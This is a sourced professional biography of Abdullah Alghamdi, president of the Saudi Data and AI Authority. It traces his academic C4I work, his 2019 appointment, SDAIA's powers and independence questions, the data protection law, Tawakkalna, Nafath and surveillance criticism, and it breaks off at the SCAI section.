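# Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority: a professional biography

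## Who is Abdullah Alghamdi, and what did he do before 2019?

Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi is a Saudi software engineer and former university professor who has headed the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) since October 2019. SDAIA, a government body that King Salman created on 30 August 2019, runs national policy on data and artificial intelligence. Before his appointment, Alghamdi taught at King Saud University in Riyadh, where he worked mainly on the computer systems that armed forces use to direct operations. He still held the post in June 2026, according to Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Prof. Abdullah Alghamdi, President, Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA)* (2026).

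Accounts of his career often use a few terms from Saudi government. Vision 2030 is the programme the government launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. The King creates state bodies and appoints senior officials by royal order. (The Saudi press often calls this a "royal decree", though decrees are normally used to enact laws.) Senior officials also hold a grade, which is separate from their job title. The "excellent rank", held by deputy ministers among others, is just below minister. Some heads of authorities hold the "rank of minister", which does not by itself give them a seat in the cabinet. Alghamdi had the excellent rank as director of the National Information Center (NIC), the older state body that runs government data systems, and he has the rank of minister at SDAIA.

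English sources spell his surname Alghamdi, Al-Ghamdi or al-Ghamdi, which are all the same Arabic name. King Saud University uses two of these spellings on its website.

Most published information about his earlier life comes from official sources. Conference organisers publish nearly identical profiles of him, which suggests that his own office supplies the text. *HE Prof Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, on the website of the American technology research firm Constellation Research, is one of the fuller copies. The longest account is *Abdullah Sharaf al-Ghamdi* (2025), an entry in the Saudi online encyclopedia Saudipedia, whose editors list SDAIA first among their sources. The Riyadh daily Arab News ran two short profiles when he took up his 2019 posts, and the second repeats most of the first. Agreement between these accounts is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the writers may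 have copied one another or drawn on the same press office.

### Education

Alghamdi earned a bachelor's degree in information systems from King Saud University in 1991, according to Arab News' *Dr. Abdullah bin Sharaf bin Jamaan Al-Ghamdi*. He then earned a master's degree in 1993 and a doctorate in 1997 from the University of Sheffield in England.

The accounts differ on the subject of his master's and doctorate. Arab News lists a master's in "software systems technology" and a doctorate in software engineering, and Saudipedia also lists software engineering for the doctorate. The official biography and Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, a profile published by a United Nations forum on internet policy, list both degrees as computer science. This is probably a difference of labels, since software engineering, the study of how to design, build and maintain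 large programs in an orderly way, is a branch of computer science. The title of his thesis would settle the matter, but none of the profiles includes it.

After his doctorate, Alghamdi did postdoctoral work at the University of Ottawa in Canada. Saudipedia and Arab News date it to 2004. His official biography gives 2005 and adds that he obtained a post-doctoral certificate in web engineering. A stay from 2004 to 2005 would fit both dates, but no account gives a start and an end.

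### King Saud University

According to Arab News, he began at the university as a teaching assistant, rose to assistant professor, and also headed a committee on postgraduate studies and staff training. He became a full professor of software engineering in 2011. Saudipedia and Arab News' 2019 profile, *Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi*, call him the first Saudi academic to reach that rank in the field. The official biography gives only the professorship and the year, though it lists other firsts. The claim may well be right, since the discipline was young in the country, but neither source that makes it explains its basis.

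All the longer accounts credit him with founding the university's software engineering department. Constellation Research and Saudipedia both call it the first in Saudi Arabia, and Saudipedia says it admitted both women and men. Arab News dates the founding to between 2010 and 2014 and describes him as still chairing the department in October 2019. He taught courses on software architecture, software engineering tools and object-oriented development. He also ran the department's bid for accreditation, which it won twice in a row, according to Saudipedia. At some point he headed the information systems department too.

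By April 2015 he had moved into the university's administration as an assistant vice rector responsible for knowledge exchange and technology transfer. This work involves putting university research to use and bringing in outside expertise. According to Saudipedia, he also supervised centres in information assurance, advanced manufacturing, renewable energy, engineering materials and biotechnology. He probably supervised them because they came under the vice rector's office, since it seems unlikely that he did research in all these fields.

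He was also a visiting professor at George Mason University in Virginia, in 2011 according to Saudipedia. George Mason has a research centre in his speciality, which the Web3D Consortium's *George Mason University C4I Center* describes as the only civilian university centre in the United States with a comprehensive programme in military information technology. None of his biographers mentions which part of the university he visited, but the shared speciality suggests it may have been this centre.

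### The C4I centre and Thakaa

That speciality is C4I, short for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence. A C4I system collects reports from sensors and units in the field, carries them over a network, and combines them into one picture that a commander uses to make decisions and send orders. At a symposium in 2015, Alghamdi said such systems join many smaller systems to assess a situation, reach a decision, carry it out at the right time and place, and then analyse the effect of each stage (King Saud University, *Prince Bandar bin Abdullah Inaugurates Symposium on Command, Control and Cybersecurity*). Civilian bodies that guard critical infrastructure also use C4I systems.

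In 2010 he set up the C4I Center for Advanced Systems at the university for this work. The official biography describes it as the second specialised centre of its kind in the world. It does not name the first, but George Mason's is an obvious candidate.

The best evidence of his work as the centre's director is King Saud University's *Visits*, a log of guests on the centre's own website. Most of the entries date from 2013 to 2015. Visitors came from the large defence contractors Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and Thales, as well as the Royal Saudi Air Force (twice in the autumn of 2013), the Saudi National Guard and the US Navy. Alghamdi would brief them on the centre's plans and then discuss joint research. As a result of such meetings, Northrop Grumman and the centre agreed on the procurement of defence tools and on training, IBM agreed to provide tools for security and simulation,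 and the firm VT MAK supplied a program for simulating battlefields. In October 2014 a general from the Interior Ministry's special security forces came to assess the laboratory and discuss training and technology transfer. The entries show that the centre had good access to the Saudi forces and their suppliers. They contain much less about what the centre built, and list no system in service.

The Interior Ministry and the university held the 2015 symposium jointly. In his opening speech, Alghamdi argued for a lasting national capacity in the field, built on a partnership between research centres and operational agencies. He believed universities could help the country own the technology instead of only buying it. He also said that electronic crime was the second most common kind of economic crime in the Middle East.

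He made much the same case at a larger event in October 2017, as chairman of the organising committee for the 2nd International Conference on C4I Solutions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was its patron. The university organised it with the Ministry of Defense, and Al Defaiya's *Riyadh to Host 2nd International C4I Solutions 2017* (2017) lists Northrop Grumman, Saudi Aramco, Lockheed Martin, the cybersecurity firm DarkMatter and the telecoms company STC among the sponsors. The theme was the coalition against terrorism. Alghamdi called command and control systems "the vital nerve of the armed forces" in that fight, in the field and in cyberspace, and warned that attackers could also hack industrial and financial firms. He linked the conference's interest in technology transfer and local expertise to Vision 2030. More than 700 people attended, many of them senior officers, according to Asharq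 Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper. According to Saudipedia, he also chaired the first conference in the series and a joint committee of the ministry and the university on acquiring command and control technology.

The centre later turned to artificial intelligence and changed its name to Thakaa, from the Arabic word for intelligence. The official biography lists the C4I centre and Thakaa as two centres that he founded, but they were probably one. Saudipedia treats them as one centre under successive names, and the university's own dates support that reading. According to King Saud University's *About the Center*, Thakaa began work in the Islamic year 1431 (2010/2011), when the C4I centre started, and the University Council formally established it by a resolution in February 2016.

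Saudipedia seems to be wrong on a different point, placing Thakaa under Monshaat, the state authority for small and medium enterprises. The university lists the centre as part of its own office for graduate studies and research. Monshaat does have a Thakaa Center, but it is in the eastern city of Khobar and helps small firms use data analytics and AI, according to the communications ministry's *Thakaa Center for Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence*. Saudipedia appears to have merged two centres with the same name.

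### Research papers

Saudipedia credits Alghamdi with about a hundred scientific papers and several patents. The official biography credits him with over 100 peer-reviewed papers and "many books". Neither source lists them.

During his C4I years, Alghamdi studied how to choose software that helps defence forces exchange data between different C4I systems, which do not readily do so. One remedy is an enterprise service bus, which routes messages between programs and converts them into a form the receiver can read. *Towards a Dynamic and Vigorous SOA ESB for C4I Architecture Framework* (Alghamdi, 2010) compares several of these products against main criteria and sub-criteria. It uses multi-criteria decision making, a family of methods in which an analyst rates each option on each criterion and combines the ratings. The results singled out two products, Mule and Fiorano.

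The other paper, *Towards Software Engineering Process for C4I Systems*, is about how to build the systems. Hussain, Al-Mutib and Alghamdi treated a C4I system as a "system of systems", in which the parts are complete systems in their own right and their local interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. They argued that conventional software engineering is a poor fit because its processes and practices cannot support certain aspects of such a system.

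This is applied work on getting large systems to function together. It is fairly close to connecting government databases, but not to machine learning.

### Industry and the Royal Court

The dates of his work for companies are the least certain in his career. According to Arab News, he was a C4I consultant with the British defence company BAE Systems "until 2010", before he went into teaching. That order cannot be right, because he was already publishing as a member of the university's faculty in 2010 and would have had to rise from teaching assistant to full professor in about a year. Saudipedia lists a consultancy at "British Aerospace Electronic Systems", presumably the same company, alongside his 2011 George Mason visit. The simplest reading is that he consulted for BAE while he held his university post, as engineering professors often do, and that the end date is uncertain by a year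 or so.

The official biography lists consulting and executive positions at "BAE Systems, IBM, and GeoSurvey", without specifying which he held where. Saudipedia lists a job as a programmer at a company called Geoserve, which may be GeoSurvey under another spelling, but no job at IBM. Arab News connects him with IBM only through a certificate as a specialist in the Rational Unified Process, a method that IBM sells for running software projects in repeated short cycles. He may also have worked for IBM, but only the official biography lists a job there. Saudipedia also lists work as a database developer and manager at the Ministry of Defense and at the Saudi Telecom Company, again without dates.

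Alghamdi's government posts matter more for his later career. The Royal Court is the King's main executive office and his link to the rest of the government, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Royal Court* (2025). Alghamdi was assistant general supervisor for digital transactions at one of its units, the Center for Communication and Knowledge Foresight ("Knowledge Prospection" in the Dubai International Project Management Forum's *H.E. Prof. Abdullah Al-Ghamdi*, a short version of the official biography). He also chaired the board of the unit's Secure Communications Center, according to Saudipedia. Both accounts say he advised the Minister of Education, but neither names the minister or gives dates. If these posts came before 2019, as seems likely, he was already working in the King's office when the King chose him to run the NIC.

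### The cybersecurity federation

The Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity, Programming and Drones trains young Saudis in those skills and runs competitions. It dates from 2017 and belongs to the Saudi Olympic Committee. Its stated goal is one programmer for every hundred Saudis by 2030, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity, Programming, and Drones* (2025).

Sources differ on Alghamdi's role in the federation. The official biography lists its founding among the national initiatives he led. Saudipedia lists him as deputy chairman of the board and then chairman, but does not mention the founding. Press reports from the federation's early days name Saud Al-Qahtani, an adviser at the Royal Court, as chairman. He held the post when the federation signed an agreement with STC for a training laboratory, according to Arab News' *Saudi Federation for Cyber Security and Programming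 signs MoU with STC*. He was still chairman in the run-up to the 2018 drone racing finals, according to Arab News' *Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity and Programming hosts Drone Racing finals*.

The two versions could both be true. Alghamdi may have done much of the work of setting up the federation while Al-Qahtani was chairman, in which case "led the founding" generously describes a deputy's role. Alghamdi's own chairmanship must have been short. Faisal Al-Khamisi has been chairman since September 2019, according to Arab News' *Faisal bin Saud Al-Khamisi* (2021), so if Alghamdi directly followed Al-Qahtani, he was chairman for some part of the time between the 2018 finals and late summer 2019.

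## How did he become president of SDAIA, and what powers does the post carry?

### The royal orders of 2019

Alghamdi became president of SDAIA in two steps, 54 days apart. On 30 August 2019 (29/12/1440 in the Islamic calendar), King Salman issued a batch of royal orders, which Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019) gives in English translation. Order A/471 created SDAIA and, under it, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI), which develops and promotes AI, and the National Data Management Office (NDMO), which sets rules for managing data. The NIC, which had started in 1979 as part of the Interior Ministry, also came under SDAIA, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). In order A/482, the King appointed Alghamdi director of the NIC, with the excellent rank.

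Order A/471 gave SDAIA a board but did not mention a president, and it left the rest of the authority's organisation open. The NIC kept all its existing powers until the legal groundwork was complete. The cabinet's Committee of Experts had 90 days to prepare that groundwork "in coordination with the National Information Center". Alghamdi had just become director of the NIC, which was therefore helping to design the new authority, so his promotion was probably not much of a surprise.

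On 23 October 2019, with about five weeks of the 90 days left, the King appointed Alghamdi president of SDAIA with the rank of minister and named Saleh Al-Othaim as his deputy, according to Saudi Gazette's *Faisal Bin Farhan new foreign minister; Saleh Al-Jasser minister of transport* (2019). Esam Al-Wagait took over the NIC. The NDMO also got a head, whom Saudi Gazette calls Tareq Al-Shadai and the Bahraini news site GDN Online calls Tareq Al Enazi. The two names probably refer to the same man, one being a family name and the other a tribal name.

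GDN Online translates Alghamdi's new title as "chairman". The Arabic word, *ra'is*, can mean either chairman or president, but Alghamdi does not chair SDAIA's board.

### Did he found SDAIA?

Business Today Middle East calls Alghamdi SDAIA's "founder and President". The official biography, as copied on Constellation Research's website, uses slightly weaker wording, listing SDAIA's establishment among the national initiatives he led.

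Legally, the King founded SDAIA, creating it by royal order when Alghamdi held no post in it. Saudipedia's entry on Alghamdi makes the narrower claim that he led the team that drafted the proposal. This is believable, since he had probably been working at the Royal Court and the King put him in charge of the NIC on the day SDAIA was created. But Saudipedia is not independent of SDAIA, and its entry on SDAIA does not mention him. The evidence supports little more than "led the drafting of the proposal, according to Saudipedia". "Founding president" would also be fair, as nobody held the post before him.

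### Who is above him?

Under order A/471, SDAIA answers directly to the prime minister, and the deputy prime minister chairs its board of directors. In 2019, King Salman was prime minister and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was his deputy. The crown prince became prime minister in September 2022 and kept the chair at SDAIA. The Jeddah daily Okaz gives him both titles in its report on the cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. Alghamdi's chairman is therefore also the prime minister to whom SDAIA answers. This puts Alghamdi close to the head of government, but if the two disagree, he can turn only to the King.

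A separate order of 30 August 2019, number 74167, named the other members of the first board. Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) also reported it. There were eight:

- the ministers of interior, commerce and investment, finance, communications and information technology, and economy and planning
- the national security adviser
- the heads of General Intelligence and of State Security, the domestic security service

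Half of them were responsible for some form of security, which is understandable because SDAIA was taking over an information centre that had grown up inside the Interior Ministry. This may also help explain the choice of a president who had spent years working on command systems for the armed forces.

SDAIA's president is not on that list, though the post was still empty when the order was issued. It is unclear whether he has joined the board since. The *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) of the Global Privacy Assembly, the international forum of data protection authorities, reports that the board's structure changed between 2021 and 2025 but does not describe the new membership.

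### What may SDAIA do?

SDAIA describes its mandate broadly. Its framework of professional standards, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes it as the Kingdom's competent authority for data and AI and the national reference for regulating, developing and handling them. According to the framework, SDAIA also has "original" competence over operations, research and innovation in the field, meaning that these tasks belong to it in the first place. Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI* carries the same text in English, but with "organization" in place of "regulation". The Arabic word covers both, but "organization" alone leaves out SDAIA's regulatory role.

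In practice the mandate comes to four kinds of work.

**Running government data systems.** According to Saudipedia, the NIC operates the government's cloud services and is the only body allowed to store government data. SDAIA's services, as listed in an Okaz article, include Absher, the platform residents use for matters such as passports and permits; Nafath, the national login; a platform for financial investigations; and biometric identification. SDAIA therefore runs much of what it regulates.

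Setting rules for data is mainly the NDMO's job. In September 2020 SDAIA adopted five policies for national data, one of which sorts government data into four levels, from top secret to public.

**Leading AI policy.** SDAIA prepared the 2020 national strategy and issues guidance on AI, but it seems to have less legal force behind it on AI than on data. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reviews the instruments that SDAIA and neighbouring regulators have issued since March 2026. One is a National AI Risk Management Framework, released on 14 July, which has organisations score each risk by its probability and impact. The framework is not binding, though DGA Group expects it to influence later rules.

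**Supervising the personal data protection law.** Here SDAIA has real powers of enforcement, over private companies as well as public bodies.

### What can the president decide himself?

The Saudi system spreads the formal decisions over several levels, and most of the important ones are above Alghamdi's.

- The King appoints the president. He has also appointed the vice president and the heads of the NIC and the NDMO, so Alghamdi does not formally choose his own senior team, whatever influence he has in private. Laws need a royal decree. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* lists the data protection law among the tools that SDAIA "developed", which presumably means that SDAIA helped to draft it.
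- The prime minister appoints the members of the board.
- The cabinet approved the Year of Artificial Intelligence, which the government declared on 10 March 2026. It also approved the statute of an international centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh, which works under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. On both occasions Alghamdi publicly thanked the King and the crown prince, according to Okaz.
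- The board approves general rules. One example is its rules on the secondary use of data, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which an organisation collected it. As Okaz reported, whoever asks for such data must have a legitimate, non-profit purpose and may receive only the minimum necessary. People who disagree with the outcome can appeal to the NDMO.

That leaves the president with the daily running of SDAIA and, in all likelihood, a large part in preparing what the board and the cabinet approve. The second role could be more important, because a board of ministers and security chiefs has little time for the details of data policy, and whoever writes its drafts usually has considerable influence over the result. This is an inference from how such bodies tend to work, as the 2019 orders do not specify it.

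As SDAIA's president, he also represents the authority on the board of King Saud University, his former employer, according to the university's *Board of Directors*.

### Where does his remit end?

The Saudi technology minister is Abdullah Al-Sawahah, the Minister of Communications and Information Technology, though foreign readers may confuse him with Alghamdi. Al-Sawahah sits in the cabinet, and his ministry is responsible for telecommunications, the technology industry and the digital economy. When the cabinet approved a new telecommunications and IT law, for instance, the ministry published his welcome for it in *وزير الاتصالات*. The communications minister also had a seat on SDAIA's first board, and so had a say in its policy.

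The two remits partly overlap. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Country Profile Saudi Arabia* describes a series of digital strategies led jointly by SDAIA, the ministry, and the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which regulates the telecoms market. All three bodies have AI on their agendas.

The Digital Government Authority, which the cabinet set up in March 2021, is easier to confuse with SDAIA because both deal with online government. It has its own board and governor, Ahmed Al-Suwaiyan. It sets policies and standards for the quality of digital public services and how well government bodies work together online, according to Furas' *Digital Government Authority* (2026), a page on a government portal. Its board approved a first regulatory framework in the summer of 2021 (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Digital Government Authority approves first regulatory framework* (2021)).

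Responsibility for Absher, for example, is divided among four bodies. SDAIA provides the platform, the Digital Government Authority sets the standards for its quality as a public service, and the NDMO's rules and the data protection law cover the data in it. The National Cybersecurity Authority oversees its security, and that authority's controls apply alongside the data protection law, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The division is least clear when one agency needs another's data, because the Digital Government Authority is supposed to integrate government bodies and SDAIA writes the policy on sharing data between them.

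### The data protection law

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is the country's first general law on the subject. The King issued it by royal decree in September 2021 and amended it in March 2023. It took effect on 14 September 2023, and organisations had a further year to comply. The law covers any processing of personal data in the Kingdom. Organisations must notify SDAIA of a data breach within 72 hours of learning of it. Fines can reach 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) and can double for repeat offenders. Anyone who discloses sensitive data to cause harm or for personal gain can go to prison for up to two years.

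SDAIA was to enforce the law for the first two years, after which the job could pass to the NDMO, depending partly on how mature the country's data sector had become (Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024)). Those two years ended in September 2025, but in April 2026 the Saudi press still described enforcement as SDAIA's job. The NDMO is part of SDAIA, so a transfer would keep enforcement within the same authority.

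SDAIA announced that its committees had issued 48 decisions in a year against organisations that broke the data protection law, according to Alsubaie, in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*. Alsubaie, who runs a privacy consultancy, calls these the first substantive wave of rulings and describes 2025 as a turning point. SDAIA has since added rules for licensing and accreditation certificates under the law (Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Issues Rules Governing Personal Data Protection Licensing, Accreditation*).

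### Can SDAIA supervise itself?

The main objection to this arrangement is that SDAIA runs some of the largest collections of personal data in the country and also enforces the law that protects them. If one of its own systems leaked, SDAIA would have to report the breach to itself, investigate it and decide whether to impose a penalty. Data protection laws elsewhere, including the European Union's, require regulators to be independent for reasons like this. The 48 decisions don't show whether SDAIA would enforce the law against itself, since a body can be strict with private companies and lenient with its own systems.

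At a closed session in September 2025, members of the Global Privacy Assembly raised issues about SDAIA's "independence and autonomy". The Global Privacy Assembly (2021) had admitted SDAIA as an observer, and the assembly's executive committee recommended it for full membership in September 2025. Members gave SDAIA until the end of the year to submit better documentation and explain the changes to its board. It stayed an observer in the meantime, as the earlier version of the assembly's resolution shows. Morocco's data protection commission formally objected to the delay.

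The resolution does not specify the members' exact concerns, so they may or may not have had the double role in mind. The questions about the board suggest that they were at least as worried about political control. The assembly's application form includes a question about who appoints the head of an authority (Global Privacy Assembly (2025)). The King appoints SDAIA's head, which is not so unusual in itself, as heads of state formally appoint regulators in other countries too. A board under the prime minister is harder to reconcile with independence.

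The assembly admitted SDAIA on 9 April 2026, after its executive committee sent members an updated recommendation and none objected between 18 March and 1 April. SDAIA's answers evidently satisfied the committee. The other members' silence is weaker evidence that they were satisfied, because the procedure counted members who took no action as agreeing, even if they had doubts.

The official position treats the two roles as parts of one job. The day after SDAIA's admission, Arab News' *Saudi AI authority to boost global data protection efforts* (2026) said SDAIA's mandate was to "manage the national data portfolio" and oversee the data protection law, and presented membership as a natural fit with both. The article does not discuss a possible conflict between them. In 2021 SDAIA probably had more of the necessary expertise than any other Saudi body, and the two-year clause suggests that the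 drafters saw its role as provisional. These are practical reasons for the arrangement, but they only support SDAIA as a temporary regulator. A lasting answer to the objection would need a supervisor outside SDAIA, and the law's fallback, the NDMO, is inside it.

### Changes since 2019

Alghamdi has outlasted most of the team that took office with him. On 15 May 2024 the King appointed Sami Muqeem vice president of SDAIA, the post Al-Othaim had held, and Al-Rabdi bin Fahd Al-Rabdi head of the NDMO (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia issues royal decrees* (2024)). Some outdated reference pages still list Al-Othaim as vice president.

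Al-Wagait seems to have stayed at the NIC. The National Center for Government Resources Systems' undated *Board of Directors* page lists him as the NIC's director and Abdulmohsen Al-Khalaf as vice minister of finance. Al-Khalaf got that job in the same round of orders in May 2024, according to Arab News, so the page must be more recent.

Alghamdi was still president on 9 October 2026, two weeks short of seven years in the post. That day he took part in a national blood donation campaign at SDAIA's headquarters and urged staff to join, according to مصري (2026), in *رئيس "سدايا" يشارك في الحملة الوطنية السنوية للتبرع بالدم*.

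## What has SDAIA done under his presidency?

Since 2019, SDAIA has written the national AI strategy, brought much of the government's data together, and run the apps people in Saudi Arabia use to deal with the state. Business Today Middle East says Alghamdi "led some of the Kingdom's most consequential digital initiatives". As president he is responsible for all this work, but there is much less evidence of what he did himself, and most of that evidence is announcements and speeches. Other officials often present SDAIA's individual services in public.

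### The 2020 strategy

Alghamdi was promoting the National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI) by March 2020, when SDAIA launched its new brand identity. He said the strategy would make better use of national resources and help create new economic sectors. In August he announced that King Salman had approved it, according to Malin in *Saudi National Strategy for Data and AI Approved*. SDAIA had spent about a year preparing the strategy and expected it to contribute to 66 of Vision 2030's goals. That count is generous because it includes goals only "indirectly" related to data and AI, and it does not measure how much the strategy would contribute to each goal.

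The public text, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), followed in October. The plan was to deal with national priorities by 2025, build an advantage in a few niche areas by 2030, and export data and AI products after that. The priority sectors were education, government, healthcare, energy and transport. The main targets for 2030 were:

- basic data and AI training for about 40% of the workforce
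- about 15,000 local specialists and 5,000 experts
- about 30 billion riyals ($8 billion) of foreign direct investment and 45 billion riyals ($12 billion) of local investment
- about 300 data and AI startups
- a place in the world's top 10 for open data and the top 20 for peer-reviewed publications in the field
- "high maturity" of legislation

None of these targets is overdue yet. SDAIA promised a wide range of indicators to track progress, but there does not seem to be a public scorecard, so it is hard to tell how much progress it had made toward them by 2026.

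Training is the easiest to check. SDAIA had trained more than a million people in AI by September 2026. Saudi Arabia has more than 15 million workers, most of them foreigners, so 40% of the total would be over 6 million. But the strategy also refers to training the "national workforce". If SDAIA counts only Saudi citizens, a million people could be much of the 40%, though some trainees are probably students or others without jobs.

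The legislation target is vaguer because the strategy does not define "high maturity". The data protection law, in force since 2023, is real progress. The local investment target includes government money, so the state's recent spending on AI companies could help to meet it even if SDAIA did little to attract investment.

Saudi officials often cite international rankings. The Public Investment Fund, which invests the state's wealth, noted that the 2024 Global AI Index ranked Saudi Arabia first for government AI strategy (PIF, 2025). The ranking is some evidence that the government has a well-developed plan, but it does not show that SDAIA has carried it out.

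### The National Data Bank

The NIC operates the National Data Bank, a central store of data from across the government. Ministries and agencies normally keep their records in separate systems, so officials who need to combine them have to go to each body separately. The data bank is supposed to give officials what the strategy calls "one single source of truth". Estishraf, a unit within the NIC, analyses the data and passes its findings to government leaders.

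Alghamdi's years of work on C4I systems may have helped him to lead this project, but they are not evidence that he designed it.

Malin reported that by August 2020 the data bank held more than 80% of government datasets, or 30% of the government's total digital assets. Two months later, the strategy described the NIC as "hosting all government data". This was presumably the aim, as SDAIA is unlikely to have collected the rest in two months.

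At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in late 2025, Alghamdi said the data bank had connected more than 400 major government systems and was the largest repository of government data in the region, according to Leaders MENA's *SDAIA President Showcases Saudi AI Vision at U.S.-Saudi Forum* (2025). He credited SDAIA rather than himself with this work.

The two figures cannot be compared to measure growth, because one counts datasets and the other counts systems. A dataset is an organised collection of records, such as a list of registered vehicles, while a system is a working piece of software that may hold one dataset or dozens. The data bank has very likely grown since 2020, but calculating by how much would require two counts of the same unit.

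SDAIA was also merging 83 data centres, owned by more than 40 government bodies, into a shared government cloud. It had used AI to study government procedures and, by its own early estimate, acting on the findings could bring the government more than $10 billion in savings and extra revenue. That figure was a forecast, so it should not count as money saved.

### Tawakkalna

SDAIA developed the Tawakkalna app in 2020 to manage movement during the pandemic. Under the curfew, workers and other residents used it to get electronic permits to go out. As restrictions eased, SDAIA added a coloured code that showed the user's health status. People could also book COVID-19 tests and see the results, and parents could get their children's login details for online school, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. In its App Store listing, *Tawakkalna Emergency*, SDAIA credits the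 app with a significant role in containing the virus. The app may well have helped to enforce the rules, but its effect on infections is hard to separate from the curfew's.

SDAIA then turned Tawakkalna into a general app for public services. In a progress presentation, SDAIA (2024) described the aim as a national application "to serve all". The app now covers education, health, justice and commerce, among other areas. *Tawakkalna app expands daily digital services for more than 36 million users*, an Arab News article (Hassan, 2026), calls it the national "super app".

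The numbers are large and still rising:

| | Early September 2026 | 10 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | over 36 million | over 36.7 million (registered) |
| Services | over 1,700 | over 1,800 |
| Organisations providing them | 370 | 380 |
| Transactions a day | over 85 million | 88 million |

The September figures come from Ahmed Al-Suwaiyan, governor of the Digital Government Authority, in the communications ministry's online notice *LEAP 2026 Day Two Sessions Highlight Integrated Government Services* (2026). The October figures come from *"توكلنا" يتجاوز 30 مليار عملية خلال 7 أعوام*, a Saudi news report by Akhbaar24.

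*Saudi Arabia*, a report on internet freedom by the American rights group Freedom House, puts the number of internet users in the country at about 36.8 million in early 2024. Tawakkalna has nearly that many registered accounts. Some belong to visitors, who may have left long ago, so the number of registered users may be higher than the number of active ones.

The daily figure also needs some care. Akhbaar24 reports 30 billion transactions over seven years, with an average of 88 million a day. At that rate, the app would have reached 30 billion in less than a year. The 88 million must therefore be a recent average, and most of the use must also be recent. (Seven years is SDAIA's age; the app is about a year younger.)

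Al-Suwaiyan explained that Tawakkalna brings the 1,800 services together, but each organisation remains responsible for designing, developing and operating its own. The NIC's director, Esam Al-Wagait, said the next step was to let people finish a transaction without switching between services. That would be harder than adding more services, because the organisations would have to make their procedures work together.

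### Nafath

Nafath is the national digital login. People use it to prove who they are when they use a government website or open a bank account online, instead of creating a new password for each service. The app can prompt users to scan their face or fingerprints with the phone's camera, and it checks the scan against national databases. Nafath has three levels of authentication, and the level each service requires depends on how sensitive the National Cybersecurity Authority classifies it as being.

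The national login is older than SDAIA. *Unified national access*, an online reference article, cites an Interior Ministry announcement from November 2016, when the justice minister and the NIC's director at the time launched services that used it. Alghamdi inherited the system along with the NIC, and SDAIA expanded it and added the mobile app.

In January 2024 the platform had over 22.1 million active users and more than 470 connected websites and apps, according to a presentation published by OECD OPSI (2024), a public-sector innovation observatory. By June people had downloaded the app 17.2 million times, which OECD OPSI's *Nafath App* equates to 75% of Saudi Arabia's adults. The project team appears to have written both texts, so these are official figures rather than OECD findings. The 75% assumes one download per person, but people who change phones may download the app again.

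In September 2026, an assistant interior minister gave a larger number, saying that 32 million digital IDs had been issued through Nafath (Ajel News' *Interior Ministry issues 32 million digital IDs via Nafath platform* (2026)). According to another Ajel News report, the ministry issues the IDs through Absher, and people then use them to reach other services through Nafath. Many holders may rarely log in, so the figure does not mean that Nafath has gained 10 million active users since 2024.

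### Surveillance and privacy

Rights groups have criticised some of these systems, and the Saudi state's use of surveillance more generally. The most specific complaints concern Absher, whose platform SDAIA now provides. Employers use it to give the foreign workers they sponsor permission to leave the country. According to Context's *Saudi snitching apps turn citizens into social media police*, Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that employers could restrict workers' movements by controlling their exit visas or the dates on them. When Absher launched in 2015, women needed a male guardian's approval to travel, and the app gave men an easy way to control this.

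Saudi law imposed the underlying restrictions, and Absher made them easier to apply. Absher predates SDAIA, so Alghamdi is not responsible for its original design, but SDAIA shares responsibility for how the platform has operated since 2019.

Early in the pandemic, the digital rights group Access Now warned that contact-tracing apps without adequate privacy safeguards could help authoritarian governments violate human rights. The warning was about the region in general and was not a finding about Tawakkalna, which was mainly for permits and health status. The concern still partly applies, because Tawakkalna linked health information to identified people and Saudi Arabia had no general data protection law in force for the app's first three years. According to the App Store page *Tawakkalna Services*, the later version may also use a phone's location even when the app is not open, though this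 does not mean that officials use the data to follow people.

The broadest criticism is from Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* (2025), which says the government relies on "pervasive surveillance" to maintain power. In its fuller 2024 report, the group gave the country 25 points out of 100 for internet freedom and described prison sentences of several decades for social media posts. Freedom House was judging the state as a whole. Its conclusion does not by itself show that the police use Tawakkalna or Nafath to find critics, but it helps explain why people might worry about them. One state body handles the login for hundreds of services and operates the central store of government data, and citizens cannot vote out the national officials who decide how to use these systems.

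The official reply is mostly a general assurance. SDAIA promised "the highest levels of security and privacy" in its description of the pandemic app. The government can also point to the data protection law, though SDAIA itself enforces it. Good security protects people against hackers and careless companies, but it does not address the critics' main concern, which is what the state itself might do with the data.

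These criticisms are all directed at the government and its systems, not at Alghamdi personally. As president, he is responsible for how SDAIA handles data, but he does not make the laws on speech, travel or worker sponsorship.

### SCAI and Humain

The Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) was the state's first main attempt at a commercial AI company. It started in 2021 and sold AI products and services for fields such as energy, healthcare and smart cities. PIF wholly owned the company and treated it as the fund's arm for AI and emerging technology, according to PIF's *Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence*.

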